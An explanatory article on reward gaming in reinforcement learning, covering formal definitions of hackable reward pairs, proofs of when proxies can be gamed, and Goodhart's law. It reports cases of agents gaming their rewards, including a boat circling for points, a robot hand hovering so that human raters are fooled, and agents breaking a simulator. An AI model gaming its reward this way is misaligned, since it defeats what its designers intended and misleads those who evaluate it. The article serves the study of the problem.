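# Reward gaming: formal definitions, the conditions that make it possible, and its detection

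## Rewards, policies and what counts as gaming

Reward gaming is a failure of machine learning in which a system scores well on the reward its designers gave it but does badly at what they wanted. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to act in ways that increase it. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use an approximation that a computer can calculate, or they train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. The proxy reward is the function used in training. The true reward is the function that would express what the designers want, and usually nobody can compute it.

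The stock example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and used the score as the reward. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. The score was the proxy reward, and the true reward, which nobody had written down, was finishing the race fast and in a good place.

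Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, reproduced this problem in environments small enough to analyse by hand. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden "performance function" that serves as the true reward. In the boat race, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 3 when it enters one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. An agent that keeps stepping onto an arrow and back off gains 3 points and loses 2 each time, so it averages half a point per step for as long as the episode lasts, while its true return stays at zero. A full lap of the eight-cell track crosses all four arrows and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, which is also half a point per step. The two behaviours therefore earn the same proxy reward and differ only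 in true reward, and this tie is enough for an agent trained on the proxy alone to find the exploit by itself.

### States, policies and returns

Theorists describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. A policy's return, J(π), is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

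The visit count F(s, a) measures how often a policy takes action a in state s, with the same discounting, so a visit at step t adds γ^t to the count. Visit counts let us write the return as a simple sum.

A simple example has two states, Track and Lagoon, and two actions, stay and move. Moving takes the agent to the other state. The agent starts on the Track, and γ is 0.5, so successive rewards are weighted by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Staying on the Track earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Staying in the Lagoon earns 3 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. Moving earns 0 under both.

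A policy that moves to the Lagoon at once and stays there collects proxy rewards of 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on. Their discounted sum is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. Visit counts give the same total. The policy takes (Track, move) once, at full weight, for a count of 1, and (Lagoon, stay) at every later step, for a count of 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3.

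The two methods always agree. The return is a sum over time steps, and nothing stops us from grouping its terms by state-action pair instead. Within a group the reward R(s, a) is a constant, so it comes out in front, and what it multiplies is exactly the visit count:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts for a fixed reward function. The table shows this for four policies, none of which leaves the Lagoon after reaching it.

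| Policy | Track, stay | Track, move | Lagoon, stay | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race: always stay on the Track | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle: go to the Lagoon at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay on the Track with probability 2/3 at each step | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1 |
| Stay on the Track with probability 1/2 at each step | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |

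The policy with probability 2/3 has visit counts exactly halfway between those of Race and Circle, and both of its returns are halfway too. The policy with probability 1/2 has action probabilities halfway between theirs, but its returns are not halfway, because an agent that flips a coin at every step soon leaves the Track and never comes back. The proofs use visit counts because returns are linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities.

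In a space with one axis for each state-action pair, every policy can be represented as a point and every reward function as a direction. A policy's return depends only on how far its point lies along the reward's direction, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat slice perpendicular to that direction. If a proxy and a true reward point in different directions, they divide the same set of policies into different slices.

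*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses these counts unchanged. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies them by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. The rescaled counts form a probability distribution called the occupancy measure, and the return becomes the expected reward of a state-action pair drawn from it. In the example, this halves every count and every return, so the order of the policies stays the same.

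The policy set contains the policies that someone treats as possible outcomes of training. It might contain every policy, only deterministic ones, or a short list. Whether gaming is possible can depend on which policies are in the set. If every policy in the set left the Lagoon as soon as it arrived, the count for (Lagoon, stay) would be zero for all of them, and each policy would get the same return under both rewards in the example.

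### Gaming, hacking and tampering

The terminology has changed over the years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used "reward hacking" and counted wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as one form of it. A year later, Leike and colleagues called one of their test problems "reward gaming" and cited the CoastRunners boat. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues appeared under both terms, used as synonyms. The website of the machine-learning conference ICML lists it as Skalse, Howe and colleagues, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, with an abstract almost identical to the other version's except that "ungameable" replaces "unhackable".

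*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead treats reward gaming as one of two kinds of reward hacking, a term it uses for any loophole in the process that determines the reward. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, the other kind, it interferes with the machinery that computes the reward: the human feedback, the observations, the code, or the memory register that holds the reward value. For instance, Super Mario World lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could give itself a higher score. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate reward model should reduce gaming, whereas tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) strictly separates tampering from gaming and does not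 cover gaming.

"Specification gaming" is the broadest of these terms. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, so the paper's examples cover flaws in both, along with tampering. In one example, a robot arm flipped a Lego block over because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. In another, a simulated walker exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

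Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". The same behaviour can fall on either side of it, depending on what the model's state includes. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt, and it puts a bag over the camera. If the state lists only which rooms are dirty, the model cannot represent what the robot did, and "tampering" seems the right word. If the state also records whether the camera is covered, covering it is an ordinary action that leads to an ordinary state, and the designers' mistake was to give that state a high reward. This is gaming by the 2018 definition.

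Some real cases are also hard to classify as either a faulty reward or tampering. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a reward learned from faulty human feedback. But it could also count as tampering, because the hand earned its reward by interfering with what the camera showed, and the 2018 list of things an agent can tamper with includes the observations. Krakovna and colleagues raise a harder case, a traffic system that earns reward for satisfying its users. The system can give good directions, or it can nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between satisfying a preference and influencing it.

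Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, instead separate flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. In their StarCraft II example, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back. The agents exploited this flaw in the reward by letting the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers patched the reward, the agents exploited a flaw in the environment and broke the simulator itself. The distinction is useful mainly because the two kinds of flaw need different repairs.

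Dharna and colleagues admit that their boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment specify the task together. They classify CoastRunners as a case of flawed rewards, but note that the boat would probably not have gone in circles if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been laid out a little differently. The mathematics supports this, because the return multiplies rewards by visit counts, and the environment determines which visit counts a policy can reach. In the two-state example, the same faulty proxy does no harm if the Lagoon is closed off.

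### Goodhart's law

Outside machine learning, the problem with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. The goal comes out lower than the proxy suggests. Every inexact measure has this problem.
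- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges that read too low above their design limit are an example.
- **Causal.** Someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an example from language models: long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, and a model that trains on a reward for length then writes longer answers that are no better.
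- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The (possibly legendary) case is the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these often occur together, and the boat seems to be such a case. Human players hit targets by driving along the route, which is also how they finish. The agent increased its hits without driving the route (causal), and its behaviour was very different from anything that had led the researchers to trust the score (extremal).

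Goodhart's law includes cases that are not reward gaming. In the plain regressional case, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best available choice, though it tends to achieve less of the goal than its proxy value suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one, in which further optimisation does harm. It again models the proxy as the sum of the goal and an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form appears. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the options with the highest proxy values, the goal falls as the proxy rises.

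### What a definition has to settle

The informal definition of gaming, "scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward", is good enough for conversation but leaves open several things that a theorem must specify.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a function as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the behaviour of some known policy. This excludes the true reward with its sign flipped. An agent trained on the flipped reward would lower the true return as it raised the "proxy", but hardly anyone would call this gaming, because the flipped reward was never a sensible stand-in. The definition by Skalse and colleagues has no such requirement, so it counts a reward and its negation as a hackable pair.

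Another question is how bad the outcome must be to count as gaming. When training on a learned reward makes a language model produce nonsense, everyone agrees that this is gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues would hesitate to use the word if the model ends up mediocre, and they conclude that a definition needs a threshold of true reward. They use the known policy's true reward as the threshold, so gaming means ending up below it. The verdict then depends heavily on which policy is chosen. The CoastRunners agent did worse than human players, who finish the race, but no worse than an untrained boat that drifts near the start, since neither of them finishes.

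An incompetent agent also earns low true reward, so a policy counts as gaming only if its proxy score is high by some standard. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the gridworld boat race to language models as text, without telling them the goal or the rewards. In the episode they illustrate, GPT-5-mini falls into the two-cell loop after step 36 of 50, which they present as reward hacking. But over 100 episodes GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 on the visible reward and 12.66 on the hidden one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07 and 48.42, and a boat that looped from the start would have earned about 25 visible points. GPT-5-mini trailed both on the proxy, so its averages look more like weak play than successful gaming.

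The remaining choice is what gaming is a property of. In ordinary speech it is a property of a policy, so the boat in the lagoon games its reward and the human player does not. It can also be a property of a training run. Skalse and colleagues sketch the typical curve, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A run stopped before the collapse would have produced no gaming, even though the two reward functions were the same.

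Skalse and colleagues define hackability for a pair of reward functions, given an environment and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the two functions rank any two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, as with Race and Circle in the table. The definition covers what could go wrong, so it applies even if no training run ever moves from Race to Circle. They chose it because nobody can predict the path that training will take. Agents often settle on policies that are far from optimal, then sometimes improve abruptly and behave quite differently. A guarantee that covers every pair of policies holds whatever path training takes. It is also very strict, and they concede that their definitions are conservative.

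## Proofs about policy rankings: why almost every proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. In a given environment, the pair R₁, R₂ is hackable relative to a policy set if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Race and Circle in the two-state example form such a reversal. If the set contains no reversals, the two reward functions are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that differ in value under R₁ but tie under R₂ do not make the reward functions hackable.

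Some unhackable pairs are of no use to a designer. A proxy equivalent to the true reward puts all the policies in the same order, so it never produces a reversal, but it doesn't simplify the ranking. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same return, so it never produces a reversal either, but an agent can't learn anything from it. Designers would like a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, still informative, and safe whatever path training takes.

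### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues start with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Each room has a reward of zero or more, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans. The table gives the return of every policy under five reward functions, each written as a list of the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

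| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

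One way to simplify a reward is to leave out some of the things the owner values. Suppose the owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because cleaning more rooms never gives a lower proxy return than cleaning fewer: one room earns at most 1, two rooms earn between 1 and 2, and three rooms earn 2. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0] and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0), but a lower true return (1 against 2).

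Another way is to ignore fine differences. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], the pair is unhackable, because the most valuable room (2) is worth less than the two least valuable rooms together (2.5). If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the attic and bedroom together (3 against 2.5), while the proxy gives 1 to the kitchen and 2 to the other two rooms combined.

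Skalse and colleagues offer an unreliable rule of thumb, that a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail it keeps. For example, if the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [3, 2, 1.5] and the proxy is [3, 2, 0], the omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the pair is still hackable. The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together by 3 to 2 under the proxy, but loses by 3 to 3.5 under the true reward. This happens because the kitchen is worth more than the difference between the attic and the bedroom. In their appendix, they say that they see no simple rule for safe omissions, and that one seems to have to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

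Unhackability also isn't transitive. The rewards [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1] are each unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1], since each leaves out only one room. But they are hackable with respect to each other, because one ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen and the other the reverse. A designer who simplifies an already simplified reward therefore has to check the result against the original.

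### What changes when policies can be random

All eight of the robot's policies are deterministic. If the agent may also choose at random, both of the safe proxies above stop being safe. The reason is easiest to see with one state and three actions, where the reward at each step depends only on the action. (Discounting multiplies every return by the same constant, so the table leaves it out.)

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
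| --- | --- | --- |
| Always a | 1 | 3 |
| Always b | 1 | 2 |
| Always c | 0 | 0 |
| a with probability 0.9, c with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The true reward ranks the three pure actions a, b, c, and the proxy keeps that order except that it ties a and b. But "always b" has a higher proxy reward than the mixture of a and c (1 against 0.9) and a lower true reward (2 against 2.7). An agent that moves from the mixture to "always b" during training gains 0.1 in proxy reward and loses 0.7 in true reward.

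If the agent plays a with probability p and c otherwise, it earns p under the proxy and 3p under the true reward, so any p between 2/3 and 1, not just 90 percent, gives a reversal against b. The proxy orders the actions correctly, apart from one tie, but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. The sizes matter for random policies because a small chance of a bad action can offset a large chance of a good one.

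The same thing happens to the robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0]. One policy always cleans just the attic and earns 1 under both rewards. Another cleans the bedroom and kitchen on 90 percent of days and only the kitchen on the rest, so its proxy return averages 0.9 and its true return averages 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues give a version with many states, in which an agent moves left or right along a line or stays put. The true reward is a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that roughly matches it. Suppose the agent is just inside the raised part of the step, with a position near the peak on one side and one off the step on the other. Moving to either side with equal probability can have a higher average true reward than staying put, because the position near the peak is so much better. But it has a lower average proxy reward, because the agent leaves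 the raised part half the time. Even rounding a reward to a few levels can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises these examples. *In any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it.* So on such a policy set, every pair of non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent is hackable. The theorem's only assumptions about the environment are that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

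A set of policies is open if you can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any way that keeps them adding up to 1, and still have a policy in the set. A policy set that contains an open set therefore has some volume. The set of all policies contains an open set, but a finite list, like the robot's eight, does not.

According to the paper's abstract, if the agent may use any stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of the two is "constant". The theorem also includes the case where the two rewards are equivalent, which the abstract leaves out. For example, a true reward and the same reward doubled are unhackable, even if neither is constant.

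### The proof when the agent can toss a coin at the start

The proof is short if the policy set contains all policies with memory. An agent with memory can toss a weighted coin before its first action, remember the result, and use it to choose which of two plans to follow for the rest of the episode.

If R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both. Otherwise, a policy that is best under R₁ and a policy that is best under R₂ would each strictly beat the other under the reward it is best for, which is a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

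Let π_λ be the policy that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return of π_λ rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum under both rewards. Any other policy π therefore has the same R₁-return as π_λ for exactly one value of λ, which we call α, and the same R₂-return for exactly one value, which we call β. These values measure how far up π lies between the worst and best policies under each reward.

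If α and β differ, choose a λ halfway between them. Suppose α is smaller. Then π_λ has a higher return than π under R₁, since λ is above α, and a lower return under R₂, since λ is below β. This contradicts our assumption that there are no reversals. So α equals β for every policy, which means both rewards put each policy at the same fraction of the way up and rank the policies in the same order.

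In the three-action example, a is best and c is worst under both rewards. Action b is two thirds of the way from c to a under the true reward but level with a under the proxy, so every mixture of a and c in which action a had weight between 2/3 and 1 produced a reversal. For these true rewards, any nontrivial unhackable proxy must put b exactly two thirds of the way from c to a.

### The proof for policies without memory

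The policies in the report so far are stationary, meaning their action probabilities depend only on the current state. A stationary agent can't remember the result of an earlier coin toss. It can toss a coin at every step, but as the Track and Lagoon example showed, this is a different policy from tossing once and remembering the result.

We can avoid this problem when the set contains all stationary policies, because some stationary policy always has the same visit counts as the coin-toss mixture, and so the same returns. For example, staying on the Track with probability 2/3 matched the halfway mixture of Race and Circle. But a smaller set may not contain that policy. The general proof needs only a small region with some volume, and it uses visit counts because returns are linear in them.

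The proof first shows that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts. Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, since a probability of zero could not be lowered. The agent therefore visits every state sometimes. Let w(s) be the total discounted visits to state s. Then F(s, a) = w(s) · π(a | s), and because w(s) is never zero, we can divide by it to recover the policy from its visit counts. Different policies in the open set thus have different visit counts. Policies and visit counts also have the same number of dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, because they add up to 1 in each state. Visit counts have |S||A| entries but obey one balance equation per state (visits must match arrivals), which also leaves |S|(|A| − 1). By invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, the visit counts therefore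 form an open set. This means that each one has a small ball around it in which every point is the visit counts of some policy in the set.

Next, the proof takes any two policies in the whole policy set that tie under R₁. They may lie far from the ball, so it makes a copy of each inside the ball by shrinking the displacements from the ball's centre to their visit counts by the same factor. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the difference between the copies' returns is the original difference shrunk by that factor, so the copies tie under a reward exactly when the original policies do.

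Let x be one of the copies. The points that tie with x under R₁ form a flat slice through x (a hyperplane), as do those that tie with x under R₂. If the slices were different, they would cross at x and divide its surroundings into four wedges. Points in one wedge would rank above x under both rewards, points in the opposite wedge would rank below x under both, and points in the other two would rank above x under one reward and below it under the other. Every wedge touches x, so part of it lies in the ball, where each point belongs to a policy. A policy from either of the last two wedges would therefore form a reversal with x.

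The slices must therefore be the same for an unhackable pair. The other copy ties with x under R₁, so it lies on the shared slice and also ties with x under R₂. The original two policies therefore tie under R₂ as well. The same argument works with R₁ and R₂ exchanged, so the two rewards have the same ties. Two rankings with the same ties and no reversals are the same ranking, which completes the proof. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from the gradients of the returns, as a special case of a more general theorem.

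The wedges exist no matter how small the angle between the slices is. The theorem is strong mainly for this reason, which is also the main argument against reading too much into it.

### Keeping only good or nearly deterministic policies

Reversals between two terrible policies might not matter, since a competent learning algorithm wouldn't end up with either. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider two smaller sets of policies. The first contains policies whose return is within some ε of the best. The second contains nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is less than 1. Their Corollary 2 shows that neither restriction helps, because both sets contain an open set.

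We can show this for the nearly deterministic policies by starting with a deterministic policy and adding noise, so that it picks an action uniformly at random with probability η in each state. If η is below 1 − δ, the main action still has a probability above δ and every other action has a positive probability, so all policies close enough to this one are also in the set. (The printed proof requires noise *above* δ, which looks like a slip.) For near-optimal policies, we add noise to an optimal policy instead. Returns change continuously, so a small enough amount of noise lowers the return by less than ε. The set of all policies close to some trusted policy also contains an open set, so staying near that policy does not remove the reversals either.

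In the three-action example, tightening the restriction increases the loss in true reward. If we keep only policies within 0.01 of the best proxy reward, "always b" remains, and so does the mixture of 99 percent a and 1 percent c, which has a proxy reward of 0.99 and a true reward of 2.97. Moving from this mixture to "always b" lowers the true reward by 0.97, compared with 0.7 under the looser restriction. Both policies also pass a test for near-determinism at δ = 0.99.

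The possible loss from a reversal depends on which reward the policies are near-optimal for. If every policy in the set is within ε of the best *true* return, reversals still exist, but none can lower the true return by more than ε. Designers who could check that condition would not need a proxy. They can check whether the policies are near-optimal under the proxy, but this does not limit the loss in true return.

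### What equivalence leaves free

A safe proxy on these sets must be equivalent to the true reward, but it needn't be identical. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for the set of all policies, two rewards are equivalent, meaning they have the same policy ordering, if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

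The simplest change is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Another, S′-redistribution, applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. As *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, a designer can raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower the reward for another so that the action's expected reward stays the same. The change therefore disappears when we write rewards as R(s, a).

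The remaining change is potential shaping, which assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. The step at time t then adds γ^(t+1)Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^tΦ(s_t) to the return. The next step cancels the first of these terms, so over the whole episode only −Φ(s₀) remains. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that this can't affect the ranking because the return changes only by the potential of the initial state, which the policy doesn't influence.

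In the Track and Lagoon example, γ is 0.5. If the Track has a potential of 0 and the Lagoon has a potential of 2, shaping adds 0 for staying on the Track, 1 for moving to the Lagoon, −1 for staying there and −2 for leaving. After discounting, Circle receives 1 at the first step and then −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, which adds up to 0. Every other policy also gets a total of 0 from the shaping. Adding the shaping to the true reward produces a function that gives as much reward for moving to the Lagoon as for staying on the Track, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. Comparing two reward functions value by value is therefore a poor way to judge whether one is a safe proxy for the other.

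The shaping term on its own is also a trivial reward, although it takes four different values. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a reward function preserves every ordering of policies exactly when all policies are optimal under the added function, that is, when they all get the same return from it. So "constant" in the abstract of Skalse and colleagues must refer to the return, not the reward function.

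With ten states and four actions, a reward function R(s, a) consists of 40 numbers, which gives it 40 degrees of freedom. Shaping accounts for ten of these (one potential per state) and scaling for one more, so the ranking fixes the other 29. Even a small error in those 29 makes a proxy hackable on the set of all policies, unless the error makes the proxy trivial. In this sense, almost every proxy can be gamed. A designer who already has the true reward can shape it freely, for instance to give an agent earlier feedback, but shaping does not help find the true reward.

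### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the theorem, but they argue that it makes rewards for narrow tasks risky. If such a reward is the proxy and people's broad values are the true reward, the pair will "invariably be hackable". Reward functions would then have to encode broad human values or risk producing behaviour that goes against them. Since encoding those values may be intractable, they suggest that alternatives to optimising rewards, such as imitation learning, may be more promising. They also consider learned reward models almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise. They recommend using such models only to learn a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

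The word "invariably" is right under their definition, apart from trivial and equivalent rewards, but it doesn't imply that an agent that does a narrow task well must end up acting against broad values. If the proxy in the three-action example instead assigns 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c, the pair is still hackable, because a mixture of 60 percent a and 40 percent c beats "always b" under the proxy (1.2 against 1) but loses under the true reward (1.8 against 2). But an agent that fully optimises this proxy always plays a, which is also best under the true reward, so the danger comes from optimising the proxy only partway.

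An appendix to Skalse and colleagues' paper shows that, in principle, some reward makes any given policy optimal. The reward is 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for all other actions. If the policy is deterministic, no agent that behaves differently can do as well. A narrow reward can therefore single out the right behaviour, but it can't also rank all the wrong behaviours correctly. This reward gives −1 for a disastrous action and a total of −2 for two harmless mistakes in the same state, so an imperfect agent could raise its return by replacing the two mistakes with the disastrous action. Writing such a reward also requires knowing the right policy in advance.

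So the case against narrow rewards depends on how close training gets to the optimum. Skalse and colleagues argue that nobody can count on its getting there, which is reasonable, but that is an empirical claim about training that the theorem doesn't support. The theorem also doesn't show that rewards become less hackable as they get broader, since a proxy that captures 99 percent of what people value is hackable, just like one that captures a single chore.

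### Is the definition too strict?

In the workshop version of their paper, Skalse and colleagues call the strictness of the definition its main limitation. They write that a hackable pair (called "gameable" in that version) is "far from a guarantee" of gaming. This criticism combines several objections, and they have better answers to some than to others.

The definition treats the proxy and the true reward alike, although only the proxy drives training. Exactly the same pairs of rewards would be hackable if we counted only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises. Any two policies that form a reversal already make such a sequence when we start with the one that has the lower proxy return.

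This is correct but doesn't address the underlying worry that training may never visit the policy with the higher true return. They concede this in their discussion of limitations, using the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. The set of all policies includes one that washes dishes badly but solves climate change, and it forms a reversal with every ordinary dishwashing policy that has a higher proxy return. But no agent will find that policy while learning to wash dishes, so nobody loses anything when training ends up elsewhere. They add that *simple* behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward are a real concern. An agent could find them early in training, people would come to trust the proxy, and further optimisation would then lower the true reward.

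The definition also ignores the size of the loss. Suppose the true rewards of the three actions are 3, 2 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 3, 1.98 and 0. The pair is hackable, but the two returns differ only by 0.02 times the probability of b, so any reversal loses less than 0.02 of true reward per step, out of a range of 3. With the earlier proxy of 1, 1 and 0, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1. A designer would accept the first proxy and should reject the second, but the definition classes both as hackable. In general, if the two returns never differ by more than B for any policy, a reversal loses less than 2B of true return.

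Skalse and colleagues suggest softening the definition by counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some ε, by counting how many policies come out in the wrong order, or by weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. They leave these ideas to future work, and the weighting would need assumptions about training that their definition was meant to avoid. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the result of training with a known policy.

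The theorem also assumes that the set of possible policies is open, so the set must include every small variation on some policy, with the action probabilities in each state varying independently. A neural network's policies usually don't form such a set. If the network has fewer adjustable parameters than the |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities that define a policy, its policies form a surface with no volume in the space of all policies. For a language model, where the state is all the text so far, even ten words of text allow far more states than any network has parameters. The theorem does not apply in such cases, and whether a safe proxy exists depends on which policies the network can represent.

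## Proofs about limited sets of policies: when a safe proxy exists

Under Theorem 1, almost every proxy is hackable, but the theorem applies only to policy sets with some volume. The cleaning robot has eight policies, and two of the proxies we tried on it were safe. Skalse and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 2. According to the theorem, if a finite policy set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to that reward and not equivalent to it. The main application is to the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite when there are finitely many states and actions. The theorem is slightly wrong as printed, but its proof is worth following first.

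### Turning the reward until two policies tie

A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so we can change it gradually. The proof starts at the true reward R₁ and moves along some path to −R₁, which reverses every ranking. Returns change continuously along the path, so two policies can't swap places without first tying. We stop at the first reward function that ties two policies which R₁ ranked strictly. No ranking has been reversed by then, so this reward function is unhackable with respect to R₁. It also has a tie that R₁ lacks, so the two reward functions are not equivalent.

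The path must avoid trivial rewards, because otherwise the first tie might be among all the policies at once. A straight line from R₁ to −R₁ passes through zero, which is a trivial reward, so the path cannot be straight.

In the three-action example, the true reward is 3 for a, 2 for b and 0 for c. Suppose the policy set contains only "always a", "always b" and "always c". We can lower a's reward from 3 to −3, then b's from 2 to −2, and reach −3, −2, 0 without ever making all three equal. The first tie comes when a's reward reaches 2, making the rewards 2, 2 and 0. These rank the three policies exactly as the proxy 1, 1, 0 did. That proxy is therefore safe on these three policies, although it failed when the agent could mix actions.

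### The missing condition

The theorem is false when there are only two policies. A reward function can only rank them as the true reward does, rank them the other way round, or tie them. If the true reward is non-trivial, the proxy is equivalent in the first case, hackable in the second and trivial in the third.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, each policy has a position c along the line, and its return under any reward is a constant plus c times a slope. Only the sign of the slope affects the ranking, so a hundred policies on a line allow no more rankings than two policies do.

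The four policies in the table of the Track and Lagoon example are such a set. None of them leaves the Lagoon, so their visit counts lie on a single line. Any non-trivial reward must therefore either reproduce their true ranking or reverse it, and the proxy reverses it.

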